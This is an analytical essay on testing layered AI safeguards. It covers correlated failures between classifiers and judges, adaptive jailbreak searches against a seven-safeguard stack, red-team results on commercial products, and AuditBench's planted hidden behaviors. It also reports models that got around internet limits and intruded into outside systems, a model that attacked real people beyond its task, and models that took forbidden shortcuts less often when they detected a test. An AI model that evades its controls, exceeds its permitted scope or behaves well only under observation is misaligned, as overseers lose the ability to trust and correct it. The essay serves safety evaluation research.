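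The Codex instruction is clearly a safeguard that suppresses a symptom. As quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, it forbids mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. OpenAI did not claim to have eliminated the habit from GPT-5.5, though a Codex user might reasonably assume it had. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so anyone can run the same requests with and without it and count how often the creatures appear. If the fixes at the source worked, a later model should pass this test with the instruction removed.

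## What a low breach rate says about each layer of defense

The instruction that keeps goblins out of Codex is a single safeguard that anyone can switch off. Systems that handle dangerous requests usually have several layers, such as the model's own training to refuse, classifiers and monitors. Testers often summarize such a system by its breach rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. A low breach rate is a good sign for the system, but very different combinations of layers can produce it.

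### The arithmetic of two layers

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual argument for layers. If the layers fail independently, the probability that an attack succeeds is the product of the probabilities that each layer misses it. Two layers that miss 10% and 20% of attacks therefore give a breach rate of 2%. A layer that misses 2% and a layer that does nothing also give 2%. The difference shows only when somebody disables a layer. Losing either layer in the first system raises the breach rate to 10% or 20%, but losing the working layer in the second raises it to 100%.

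Layers often don't fail independently. For two layers that see the same requests, either of which can block a request, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula:

breach rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of attacks that the layers miss, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each layer misses 10%, the breach rate is 1% at ρ = 0, 5.5% at ρ = 0.5 and 10% at ρ = 1. At ρ = 0.5, the second layer misses 55% of the attacks that get past the first, although it misses 10% of attacks overall. When the layers have different miss rates, ρ can't reach 1. If one layer misses 10% and the other 20%, ρ can be at most 0.67, which gives a breach rate of 10%, the same as for the better layer alone.

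Layers can fail together without sharing a flaw, because some requests are harder to catch than others. Suppose one request in ten is hard. Each of two layers misses 82% of the hard requests and 2% of the others, and within each group the layers fail independently. Each layer then misses 10% of requests overall, but both miss 6.8% of requests, so ρ = 0.64.

A second layer helps whenever it catches something the first one misses, even if the two layers' failures are highly correlated. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that AI systems need several layers because no single technique is safe enough. But how much each additional layer helps depends on the correlation, which can't be calculated from the breach rate alone or from the layers' separate miss rates alone.

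### Judges that miss the same actions

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this correlation for layers that check an AI agent's actions before they run. The test included 560 actions that the layers should have blocked. One layer consisted of 174 fixed text patterns, and four others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair of layers | Misses alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
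|---|---|---|---|
| Two Claude judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Text patterns and a Claude judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two Claude judges each missed 59 actions, and 29 of these were the same, a correlation of about 0.43. The text patterns and a judge had only 7 missed actions in common, close to what we would expect if their misses were independent. Yang converts such results into an effective number of independent layers, which is about 1.3 for the two judges and 2.1 for the text patterns paired with a judge. Misses overlapped almost as much between judges from different companies as between judges from the same company. Some actions are harder for all judges to catch, and this shared difficulty explains between 32% and 62% of the overlap among judges, depending on the estimation method.

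A layer can be weak even if it fails independently of the others. The text patterns missed 53% of a set of unfamiliar actions, mostly about cloud computing, even though nobody was trying to evade them. An attacker who knew the patterns could avoid them all. The formal tests found no significant correlation between the patterns and the judges, but they didn't establish that the two are independent.

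Yang then added patterns for cloud computing, which reduced the pattern layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. When this layer worked alongside any three of the judges, the new patterns stopped no additional actions, because the judges already caught every newly covered action and so had been masking this gap in the patterns.

Even a layer's own miss rate depends on how the tester counts. One judge often referred actions to a human reviewer instead of blocking them. It missed 1.4% of the harmful actions if a referral counts as a catch and 9.8% if it doesn't. The lower figure is right only if a human reviews the referrals and decides them correctly.

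### Seven safeguards around an open model

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open-weight model from 2023, against adaptive attacks. For each of 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark, they used an automated search to try to get a harmful answer, with information about which safeguards were in place. They ran every search three times with different random seeds, and another language model graded the answers.

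The breach rate was 74% without safeguards and 2% with all seven. Nearly all of the reduction came from the guard model, a separate language model that classifies requests and answers. It lowered the rate to 3% on its own, while the other six safeguards together lowered it only to 57%.

| Safeguard | What it does | Breach rate alone | Answers left unchanged (of 800) | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
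| None | – | 74% | 800 | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks improbable text | 72% | 800 | 8% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | Blocks text with unusual surface features | 74% | 793 | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | Reads the model's activations near the input | 75% | 800 | 15% |
| Middle-layer probe | Reads activations halfway through the model | 73% | 770 | 26% |
| Priming prompt | Tells the model to refuse harmful requests | 75% | 3 | 39% |
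| Perturbation aggregator | Asks about several altered copies and takes a vote | 65% | 0 | 20% |
| Guard model | Classifies requests and answers | 3% | 14 | 26% |

The searches against individual safeguards started from prompts that had already worked on the unprotected model, which explains why two of the rates are slightly above 74%. For the column on unchanged answers, the researchers ran the same 800 attack prompts through every safeguard. Four of the seven safeguards returned the model's answer unchanged almost every time, so they had almost no effect on these prompts.

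With the guard model in place, the breach rate was 2% or 3% whether or not the other six layers were there. That difference was too small to distinguish from chance, so the breach rate didn't show what the other six contributed.

### Shared vulnerability, shared failure and the assembled result

One way to look for overlapping weaknesses is to attack each safeguard separately and check whether the same harmful requests succeed. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that this measures only shared vulnerability, because the attacker uses a different prompt against each safeguard. The formula for two layers instead requires the rate at which both fail on the same prompt. A developer ultimately cares about how often an attacker succeeds against the whole system.

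None of these three quantities can be used in place of another. Suppose an attacker can get every request past safeguard A with one prompt and past safeguard B with another, but each safeguard blocks the prompt that beats the other. Their shared vulnerability is complete, although they don't both fail on either prompt. The result when the safeguards are combined also depends on whether an attacker can find a third prompt that passes both, and on whether one safeguard changes what the next one receives.

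For the 15 pairs of safeguards that don't include the guard model, the correlation in vulnerability was between 0.49 and 0.65. This isn't strong evidence of common weaknesses, because repeated attacks on the model with no safeguards correlated about as strongly, at 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, or 0.62 on average. Only five pairs of safeguards exceeded this average, by at most 0.026, which is much less than the spread across those runs. Most of the correlation came from the requests themselves, since some are much easier to get answered than others. Accounting for this difficulty removed 71% of the correlation.

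Two safeguards can also fail on the same prompts because neither blocks anything, which can be mistaken for a shared weakness. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of the 800 prompts, so both always gave the same result as the unprotected model, and their correlation was 1. Including a run without safeguards makes this easy to see. This part of the study used only one of the three repetitions, so there is no estimate of how much its results vary by chance.

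### Component tests that were too optimistic

After testing each safeguard separately, developers still have to combine the results. Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted each stack's breach rate by counting the requests that had succeeded against every one of its safeguards in separate tests. They then attacked the assembled stacks.

| Stack | Best safeguard alone | Predicted breach rate | Measured breach rate |
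|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Six, without the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly statistic | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| Middle-layer probe and priming prompt | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| Token-anomaly statistic and aggregator | 65% | 59% | 66% |

The prediction was too low for every stack except the full one, where the guard model left almost no room for the predicted and actual rates to differ. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone.

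The researchers attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards, but the two-layer formula suggests a simpler cause for much of it, the randomness of the search. The search sometimes fails by bad luck, and the prediction counts each such failure as protection. Two separate runs against the unprotected model each succeed 74% of the time and correlate at 0.62, which means both succeed on about 67% of requests. So the method would predict that adding two safeguards that do nothing lowers the breach rate from 74% to 67%. That 7-point error is close to the gaps for the four pairs, which were 7 to 9 points. With six safeguards, the search has more chances to fail by luck, so the prediction understates the breach rate even more.

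Interactions between safeguards clearly did matter for harmless requests, where no search was involved. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60 of 100 harmless requests were refused by at least one of them. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. Two of the safeguards change how the model generates its answer, and in combination they caused new refusals. On a second set of 400 harmless requests, the predicted refusal rate was 90%, but the stack refused 398 (99.5%).

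The full stack therefore lowered the guard model's breach rate by at most about one percentage point, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 26% to 83%. A breach rate means little without the refusal rate for harmless requests, since a system that refuses everything has a breach rate of zero.

### How much the grader matters

The grading model also made errors. In 4.7% of cases, it changed its verdict on whether an answer was harmful when it judged the same answer again. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore collected five judgments of each answer and used the majority verdict. Majority verdicts from two separate sets of judgments on the same answers correlated at 0.93, compared with 0.62 between repeated attacks, so most of the variation came from the attack rather than the grader.

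The grader also declined to judge 240 of 8,003 answers, often because they were harmful. A second grading model classified 167 of these as breaches. Counting them as safe would have lowered the measured breach rates by 7 to 9 points for most safeguards. One researcher labeled 618 of the hardest answers without seeing the grader's verdict and found 494 breaches, compared with 402 in the automatic labels, so the true breach rates may be somewhat higher than measured. These errors are far too small to explain the difference between 3% and 74%, but they could change the order of the six weaker safeguards.

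### A different attack reverses the ranking

The obvious conclusion would be to keep the guard model and drop the rest. Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried a second kind of automated attack, with about a thirtieth as many attempts per request:

| Safeguard | Breach rate, first attack | Breach rate, second attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 19% |
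| Priming prompt | 75% | 7% |

The second attack was much weaker against the unprotected model but more than six times as successful against the guard model. Against this attack, the guard model was little better than no safeguard, while the priming prompt, which had seemed useless, was the best of the seven. More attempts might have shown the priming prompt to be less effective, but the small number of attempts can't explain why the guard model did worse. Removing every layer that did nothing against the first attack would have removed the strongest defense against the second.

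The likelihood filter's performance also depended on the attack. It blocked every prompt from an older type of attack and none from the main search. The middle-layer probe blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their plain form, but none after the search had adapted them. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) reports a similar pattern for detectors of malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads. The best detector changed with the test set, and its performance depended on the threshold.

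Results also changed with the model behind the safeguards. On Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses more readily than Vicuna, the unprotected breach rate was 15%. None of 300 attacks succeeded against the full stack, though the true breach rate could still be as high as about 1%, and the stack also refused all 500 harmless requests. Without the guard model, 6.3% of attacks succeeded, compared with a predicted 1.3%. The middle-layer probe now blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, but nearly all of them would have failed anyway, so blocking them made almost no difference to the results.

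Both models are small, date from 2023 and are far weaker than today's leading systems. The attacks used single messages, not long conversations. The correlations are hardest to estimate for the safeguards that work best, because those safeguards rarely fail. The exact numbers are unlikely to carry over to a commercial system, but the same errors of interpretation could occur with any model.

### What developers publish

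OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) is unusually informative about the individual layers of defense against biological misuse in a product that can browse the web and run programs. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier then flags content about biology, and a reasoning model checks whether the flagged content is dangerous.

| Layer | Test material | Result |
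|---|---|---|
| Model training | Difficult prompts from testers with relevant PhDs | 87.9% safe answers |
| Model training | Risky prompts resembling real traffic | 96.9% safe answers |
| Topic classifier | A sample representing real traffic | Caught 96.0% of biology content |
| Reasoning monitor | Difficult examples, including an earlier version's mistakes | Caught 83.8% of dangerous content |

The system blocks an answer only if the classifier passes it to the monitor and the monitor then flags it, so a miss by either one lets the answer through. Their miss rates therefore can't be multiplied as if each could block an answer on its own. If their errors are independent, together they catch 0.960 · 0.838, or about 80%, of dangerous answers and miss about 20%, which is more than either misses alone. The combined miss rate would be lower if they tended to miss the same answers, because an answer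 that both miss counts as only one miss for the system.

If the model gives an unsafe answer to 12.1% of the difficult prompts and the other layers miss 20% of those answers, the breach rate is 2.4%. This estimate is not reliable, because the layers were tested on three different sets of material. Even if all the rates applied to the same prompts, the breach rate could be from 0% to 12.1%, depending on how the failures overlap. OpenAI does not make this calculation. It describes the model's unsafe answers as the cases where the other safeguards are needed.

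The card also reports tests of the assembled product. Sixteen experts tried to get around an early version of the safeguards and submitted 179 sets of conversations, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's thresholds for biological risk. In each case, OpenAI fixed the problem or decided that the content was allowed. These numbers don't give a breach rate, since the experts submitted only conversations that seemed worth reporting.

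FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, spent 40 hours testing the same product and found three vulnerabilities that got past some layers but not all. A count of successful attacks would include none of them, although each one reveals a weak layer. FAR.AI also warned that the system's reliance on monitoring made it "a potential single point of failure". Recording which layers an unsuccessful attack defeats takes little effort and gives much more information than recording only the final outcome.

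OpenAI published results for how well its new model, without its surrounding safeguards, resisted malicious instructions hidden in web pages. In one test, the model resisted 67% of attempts to steal data, down from 75% for an earlier model, Operator o3. Other layers may well have made up for this decline, but readers might not have noticed it if OpenAI had published only a result for the whole product.

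Anthropic's published tests focus more on the whole system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that screen conversations about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Paid testers looked for high-risk vulnerabilities, each defined as a single method that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
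|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

These counts are small. If reading requests and answers together had brought no improvement, the expected number of vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries would have been about four, and testers would have found two or fewer about a fifth of the time. The researchers also changed the questions and payments for the third system. Testers in the bounty program found no method that got answers to all eight questions in nearly as much detail as an unprotected model would give, but experts outside the program used automated tools and considerable effort to find universal attacks.

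The third system matched the second with less than a fifth of the computation. Its first classifier sent about 10% of traffic to a stronger one, and the researchers set the first to flag the vast majority of known attack examples. The similar totals don't show how many attacks the first classifier missed, or whether the stronger one would have caught them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes earlier work on the same arrangement, with a probe as the first classifier. That arrangement kept most of the language model's accuracy while using little more computation than the probe alone.

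Cunningham and colleagues combined a probe with a separate classifier in their final system because the two seemed to pick up different signals. The combination did better than either alone on a fixed set of attacks, which is the right kind of evidence for adding a layer. The system flagged only 0.05% of real traffic, but this figure mainly measures how rarely it disturbs ordinary users, not how many attacks it misses.

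OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that a more recent system, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to obtain forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures cover only one layer of defense, because OpenAI surrounds both models with classifiers. To work out Astra's breach rate, readers would also need to know what share of the remaining 8.5% the classifiers catch.

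### A model that refused 2% inside a system that refused 100%

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) includes results for all four cells of the comparison that identifies masking. SecureBio, an independent evaluator, tested several versions of OpenAI's model in autumn 2026, before its release in November. One benchmark asked for help with evading the safety screening of DNA orders. SecureBio ran it both with the production safeguards on and with the biology classifiers off. With the classifiers off, only the model's own training could produce a refusal.

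| Version of the model | Refusals with production safeguards | Refusals with biology classifiers off |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 100% | 2.1% |
| Updated version | 100% | 100% |

Repairing the early version raised refusals by 98 points with the classifiers off, but made no visible difference with them on, because the early version already looked perfect. The flaw was new, since earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused every request in the same test without the classifiers. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's system card, the company adjusted the model's refusal boundaries after seeing its resistance to attacks decline.

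The classifiers worked, and an ordinary user would not have obtained this help from the early version. But SecureBio notes that attackers might get past the classifiers, and that OpenAI may turn them off for trusted customers. In either case, the only remaining barrier would have been the model's own refusals, which were almost entirely missing in the early version. SecureBio reported the problem on October 30 and received updated versions a week later. The result covers one benchmark, so it doesn't show whether refusals had also weakened on other kinds of biological requests.

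## Whether to test the parts or the whole

SecureBio's two tests of the early GPT-6.2 Astra had opposite results. A developer needs the result with the classifiers on to decide whether to release the product, and the result without them to decide whether to switch them off for a trusted customer. Testing takes time and money, so developers have to decide how much of each kind to do.

### The case for testing the whole system

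A faulty component harms people only through the systems built with it. For example, a reward model that overrates flattery harms nobody until a product flatters its users, so it seems sensible to test the product.

Testing the whole is difficult because one model usually belongs to several systems. It may run with classifiers for the public, without them for trusted customers, and under different controls inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) notes that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, although the risks also depend on how developers use the models internally. In 2026, OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary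 for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

Components also interact, so improving one can make the whole worse. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) calls this a self-defeating improvement. Engineers replace one model with a better one and retrain every model that depends on it, yet at least one of those models gets worse. The researchers found such cases in a realistic system that detects cars and pedestrians in stereo images.

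Improving one model can make a later model worse for several reasons. The improved model may discard information that the later model needs. For example, an image model that gets better at separating cats from dogs may start to represent all dogs alike, so a later model can no longer identify breeds. The later model may also be too simple to use the improved input, or have too few training examples to learn how. When two models feed a third, an update can make one of them a copy of the other, and the third model loses whatever the old version contributed.

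Improving one layer of a defense can weaken the whole if the layers then fail on the same inputs. Suppose two classifiers screen requests and fail independently, one missing 20% of attacks and the other 10%. Together they miss 2%. If engineers replace the weaker classifier with a copy of the stronger one, that layer's miss rate falls from 20% to 10%. But both classifiers now miss the same attacks, so the system's miss rate rises from 2% to 10%.

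Changes can also pass tests separately but fail together, as may have happened with GPT-4o. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a detector of fake medical images that revises itself in rounds. In one round it accepted seven changes, each safe on its own. Afterwards it correctly identified 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes, whereas before it had been better at identifying fakes. Ten more rounds did not fix the problem.

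Components can interact, which is a good reason to test them in combination, but an end-to-end evaluation tests only the current combination. Ten components that each have an old and a new version can form 1,024 combinations. An end-to-end test would reveal the rise from 2% to 10% in the classifier example, but engineers would have to compare the attacks that each classifier misses to learn why it happened.

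Another argument for testing the whole is that component tests often use the wrong inputs. Reward-model benchmarks, for example, score fixed responses rather than the ones the policy writes. Wu and colleagues add that updating an earlier model can change a component's inputs even if the component itself stays the same.

Developers can answer most of this objection by recording the inputs a component receives in the pipeline and testing it on them. But those inputs depend on the safeguards in place at the time. If a KL penalty keeps the policy from writing a certain bad response, a sample of the policy's responses will almost never include it, so a test on that sample will not show that the reward model scores it too highly. Some of the test inputs should therefore come from runs with a weaker safeguard.

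### The case for testing components

An end-to-end test measures one combination of components at one setting, and a masked flaw barely changes the result. In the example with the KL penalty at β = 2, the overrated response made up 0.015% of the policy's answers, so a tester would need to sample about 20,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it. Scoring that response with the reward model would reveal the error immediately, but the tester would first have to think of trying it.

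Bajaj distinguishes failures that go unnoticed because nobody has installed the right measurement from failures that no measurement of the available signals could reveal. A masked flaw is close to the second kind for developers who look only at the finished model's answers, since those answers are nearly the same with or without the flaw. More end-to-end tests at the same setting therefore help very little, while testing the component provides a new signal.

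Bajaj also classified 36 verifiable public incidents with deployed AI systems and found that 53% had escaped both monitoring and evaluation. This percentage is only rough, because public incidents are not a random sample and incidents in one of Bajaj's six classes count as undetected by definition. It also doesn't separate flaws that were masked from flaws that were missed because there was no test for them.

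Components should have their own tests, partly because a change in conditions can expose a flaw that was harmless before. Retesting the whole system after every change would work for changes that developers make knowingly, provided that the tests measure the right behavior. But when an attacker finds a way past a classifier, conditions change without a new release, so nothing prompts developers to retest. And if a test fails after an update, it may not show which component is faulty.

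### When a hidden flaw is not worth fixing

A flaw behind a permanent safeguard may never do any harm. If a program restricts a model's answers to one of four letters, it doesn't matter that the checker would misjudge a long explanation. More generally, a repair is worth its cost C if

C < p · L,

where p is the probability that the safeguard weakens while the component is still in use, and L is the loss that would follow. If a repair costs $100,000 and exposure would cost $5 million, p has to exceed 2%. The cost should include the chance that the repair itself makes something worse, as self-defeating improvements and off-target drift both show can happen.

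The weak point of this argument is the estimate of p, because engineers may not know which faults a safeguard is masking. When Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround in their sampling code, they didn't know that it was masking the top-k fault.

Developers can handle a known flaw with less work than a repair by recording it next to the safeguard and adding an automatic check that blocks any change to the safeguard until somebody retests the component. This makes the masking more like deliberate fault tolerance. It still requires testing the component at least once to find the flaw.

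Another objection to testing components is that developers can game the scores. A team can tune its reward model to RewardBench, as Malik and colleagues suspect some have done, and the resulting policies may be no better. Keeping some test material secret and replacing it regularly reduces the problem. Developers can also game end-to-end scores, as Kutasov and colleagues showed by training a model on scenarios much like those in its safety test. Measuring at both levels offers some protection, because a component score that keeps rising while the policy's performance stays the same is a warning sign.

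### Weakening a safeguard, removing it, or planting a flaw

Ablations let developers learn about a component from end-to-end results.

Developers can vary a safeguard's strength to see how much weakening the pipeline tolerates, but small reductions can be falsely reassuring. In the KL example, lowering β from 2 to 1.5 leaves the share of bad answers below 0.1%, but the share rises steeply just below that setting. The test should therefore include weaker settings than any the team expects to use. It also can't identify the faulty component, since a weaker penalty can expose errors in the reward model, the checker or the training code.

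Another option is to include an experimental arm with no defense. A 2% breach rate is impressive if the same attack succeeds 74% of the time on an unprotected model, but nearly meaningless if it succeeds 3% of the time. The undefended arm also helps identify layers that do nothing, as it did in the study of seven safeguards around Vicuna. But the comparison measures only the safeguards' combined effect against that attack. For dangerous capabilities, the undefended arm also has to run in isolation, where conditions may differ from the real product's.

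Neither experiment shows whether developers' tests would detect a flaw. Developers can find out by planting a known one. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *AuditBench*, training 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery, inventing citations or secret loyalty to a country. They taught half the versions through example conversations and half through documents describing the behavior, then trained all of them not to confess. A separate check confirmed that every version showed its behavior more often than the original model did.

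An investigating agent, run by Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each version and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behavior. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times per version for each set of tools:

| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and raw text completion | About 35% |
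| The same, with another model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat and a method that steers the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

This measure is generous because it allows ten guesses, yet ordinary chat still missed almost two thirds of the planted behaviors. Results also differed greatly between behaviors, which the averages don't show. The investigator detected undue deference to users in 41 of 64 runs with the Petri transcripts, compared with 17 without them. But it detected a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs with the transcripts, compared with 60 without them.

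The study also found that several tools brought out good evidence when tested separately but did not help the investigator agent find the behavior. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, and sometimes it couldn't tell the useful output from noise or draw the right conclusion from it. The researchers still relied on separate tests to develop the tools, because running a full investigation for every design decision would have been impractical.

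Planted flaws can also help estimate how many natural ones remain, a method software engineers call error seeding. Suppose a team plants 20 flaws, and its tests find 12 (60%) along with 6 that nobody planted. If natural flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, there were about 10 natural flaws, and about 4 remain. That assumption is hard to defend, because how researchers plant a flaw can matter as much as the quality of the test. In AuditBench, the best tool found 87% of behaviors when models learned them from documents and had the milder training against confessing. When models learned them from conversations and had the stronger training, the tool offered little advantage over ordinary chat.

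A developer could make a reward model overrate one harmless phrase, then count how often the phrase appears in the policy's answers with the safeguard at full strength and with it weakened.

### Dividing the credit between layers

Ablations can give contradictory results about which layers matter. Suppose that every attack succeeds against an unprotected model, and that each of two layers blocks the same 90% of attacks. Adding either layer to the unprotected model cuts the breach rate from 100% to 10%, but removing either one from the complete system leaves the rate at 10%. A team that tested only removals might conclude that it needs neither layer and discard both, which would raise the breach rate to 100%.

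The Shapley value, a method from game theory, resolves the contradiction by averaging a layer's contribution over every possible order of adding the layers. Here each layer contributes 90 points if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so each gets credit for 45. The credits add up to the system's total, and identical layers get equal credit.

But an equal split hides what a developer most needs to know. These three systems all block 90% of attacks, and in all of them each layer has a Shapley value of 45:

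| How the two layers work | Either layer alone blocks | Both block | Loss if one layer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both block the same attacks | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| Each blocks different attacks | 45% | 90% | 45 points |
| One flags attacks and the other blocks only what it flags | 0% | 90% | 90 points |

The system in the top row can lose either layer without harm, but the one in the bottom row needs both. Developers can tell them apart by calculating the interaction, which is the share of attacks blocked by both layers together minus the sum of the shares blocked by each alone (assuming that an unprotected model blocks nothing). It is −90 for the duplicates, 0 for the layers that block different attacks, and +90 for the layers that depend on each other. Publishing the results for all four combinations is better still, since readers can then calculate any of these measures.

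The number of combinations doubles with each added layer. Seven layers have 128 combinations, so a complete test at 300 attacks per combination takes 38,400 attacks. Testing only the unprotected model, each single layer, every pair and the full stack takes 30 combinations and reveals most duplicates, but it misses interactions that need three or more layers. The results also depend on the attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard model would get nearly all the credit under one of their attacks and very little under the other.

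### How often to test each layer

A duplicate layer adds protection only after the other layer breaks, so its value depends on how soon somebody notices the break. Reliability engineers have worked out this problem for equipment such as standby pumps, whose faults stay hidden until a test or an emergency.

Suppose a layer develops hidden faults at a rate of λ per month, and engineers test it every T months and repair whatever they find. At time t after a test, the layer is broken with a probability of about λt, which averages λT/2 over the interval. With two independent layers, the probability that both are broken is about (λt)², and its average is

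(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (λt)² dt = (λT)²/3.

The table uses λ = 0.01, or a 1% chance of a fault each month, and shows how much of the time the system has no working layer:

| Arrangement | Yearly tests | Tests every two years |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 6% | 12% |
| Two layers, each tested separately | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Two layers, tested only as a whole | 3.8% | 7.4% |

Doubling the interval between tests doubles the risk for a single layer but quadruples it for a pair of layers that engineers test separately. The bottom row shows that the second layer loses most of its value when engineers run only end-to-end tests. The system passes as long as one layer works, so nobody repairs a broken layer until the other has broken too. On average that takes 150 months, and the system then stays unprotected for another 6 months until the next yearly test.

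Engineers can reduce the risk further by staggering the tests, without adding any. If they test one layer in January and the other in July, the formula becomes 5(λT)²/24, and the yearly figure falls from 0.5% to 0.3%.

The analogy with AI fails in several ways. Pumps wear out gradually, while a classifier's reliability usually changes when somebody updates it, when the model behind it changes, or when attackers learn something new. Testing after such changes is therefore more important than testing on a fixed schedule. A reward model may also be faulty from its first day, whereas the formula assumes that every layer starts sound.

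AI layers also don't always fail independently. If one fault in ten breaks both layers at once, those shared faults alone leave the system unprotected about 0.6% of the time with yearly tests, more than the 0.5% from independent faults. A layer can also fail only in part, as when a classifier catches most attacks but reliably misses one kind. Finally, attackers look for requests that every layer misses, whereas an emergency is no more likely to happen when both pumps are broken. The figures for AI systems could therefore be far worse than the formula suggests, though its main lesson, that backup layers need separate tests, still holds.

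### Models that recognize a test

Test results are also less reliable if a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that allow people to monitor these systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

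A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently. Anthropic looked for an effect by examining Mythos 5.2's internal activations during automated audits. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that a judge model linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the behavior better or worse, or by how much.

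A small experiment on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line announcing a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison comes from one artificial environment. If the result holds up, a developer who tested Fable 5.2 only with the announcement would underestimate its cheating by a factor of almost five.

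Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured shifted success rates substantially, in one direction when the description was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. The gap between evaluations and real use was largest for models that often misjudged the purpose of the test.

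The experiments used different models and tasks, so their results don't necessarily conflict. But they rule out a simple correction, such as assuming that real behavior is always somewhat worse than test behavior. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even if the model's reasoning refers to a simulation. They studied an incident in which Mythos 5 attempted to attack real people outside its assigned task. In replications, the model often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

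A model that restrains itself only when it detects signs of a test causes an effect very close to masking. Those signs act as an accidental safeguard that disappears in ordinary use. Developers can look for this effect as they would with any other safeguard, by running the same task with and without the signs, although they may not know which signs the model relies on.

This problem affects tests of the policy, whether alone or in the assembled system. A classifier or reward model that only scores stored text has much less opportunity to act differently in a test. Tests of such components therefore keep more of their value as policies become more aware of being tested, which strengthens the case for component testing, but they can't replace tests of the policy. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment,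 and adversarial audits, and explains where each falls short.

### Who can test the components in late 2026

Outsiders need different kinds of access for these tests. To compare a model with and without its classifiers, they need only a version with the classifiers switched off, which SecureBio had for GPT-6.2 Astra. To check a reward model on the policy's responses, they need the reward model or records of its scores. To vary a KL penalty, they need the developer to run additional training.

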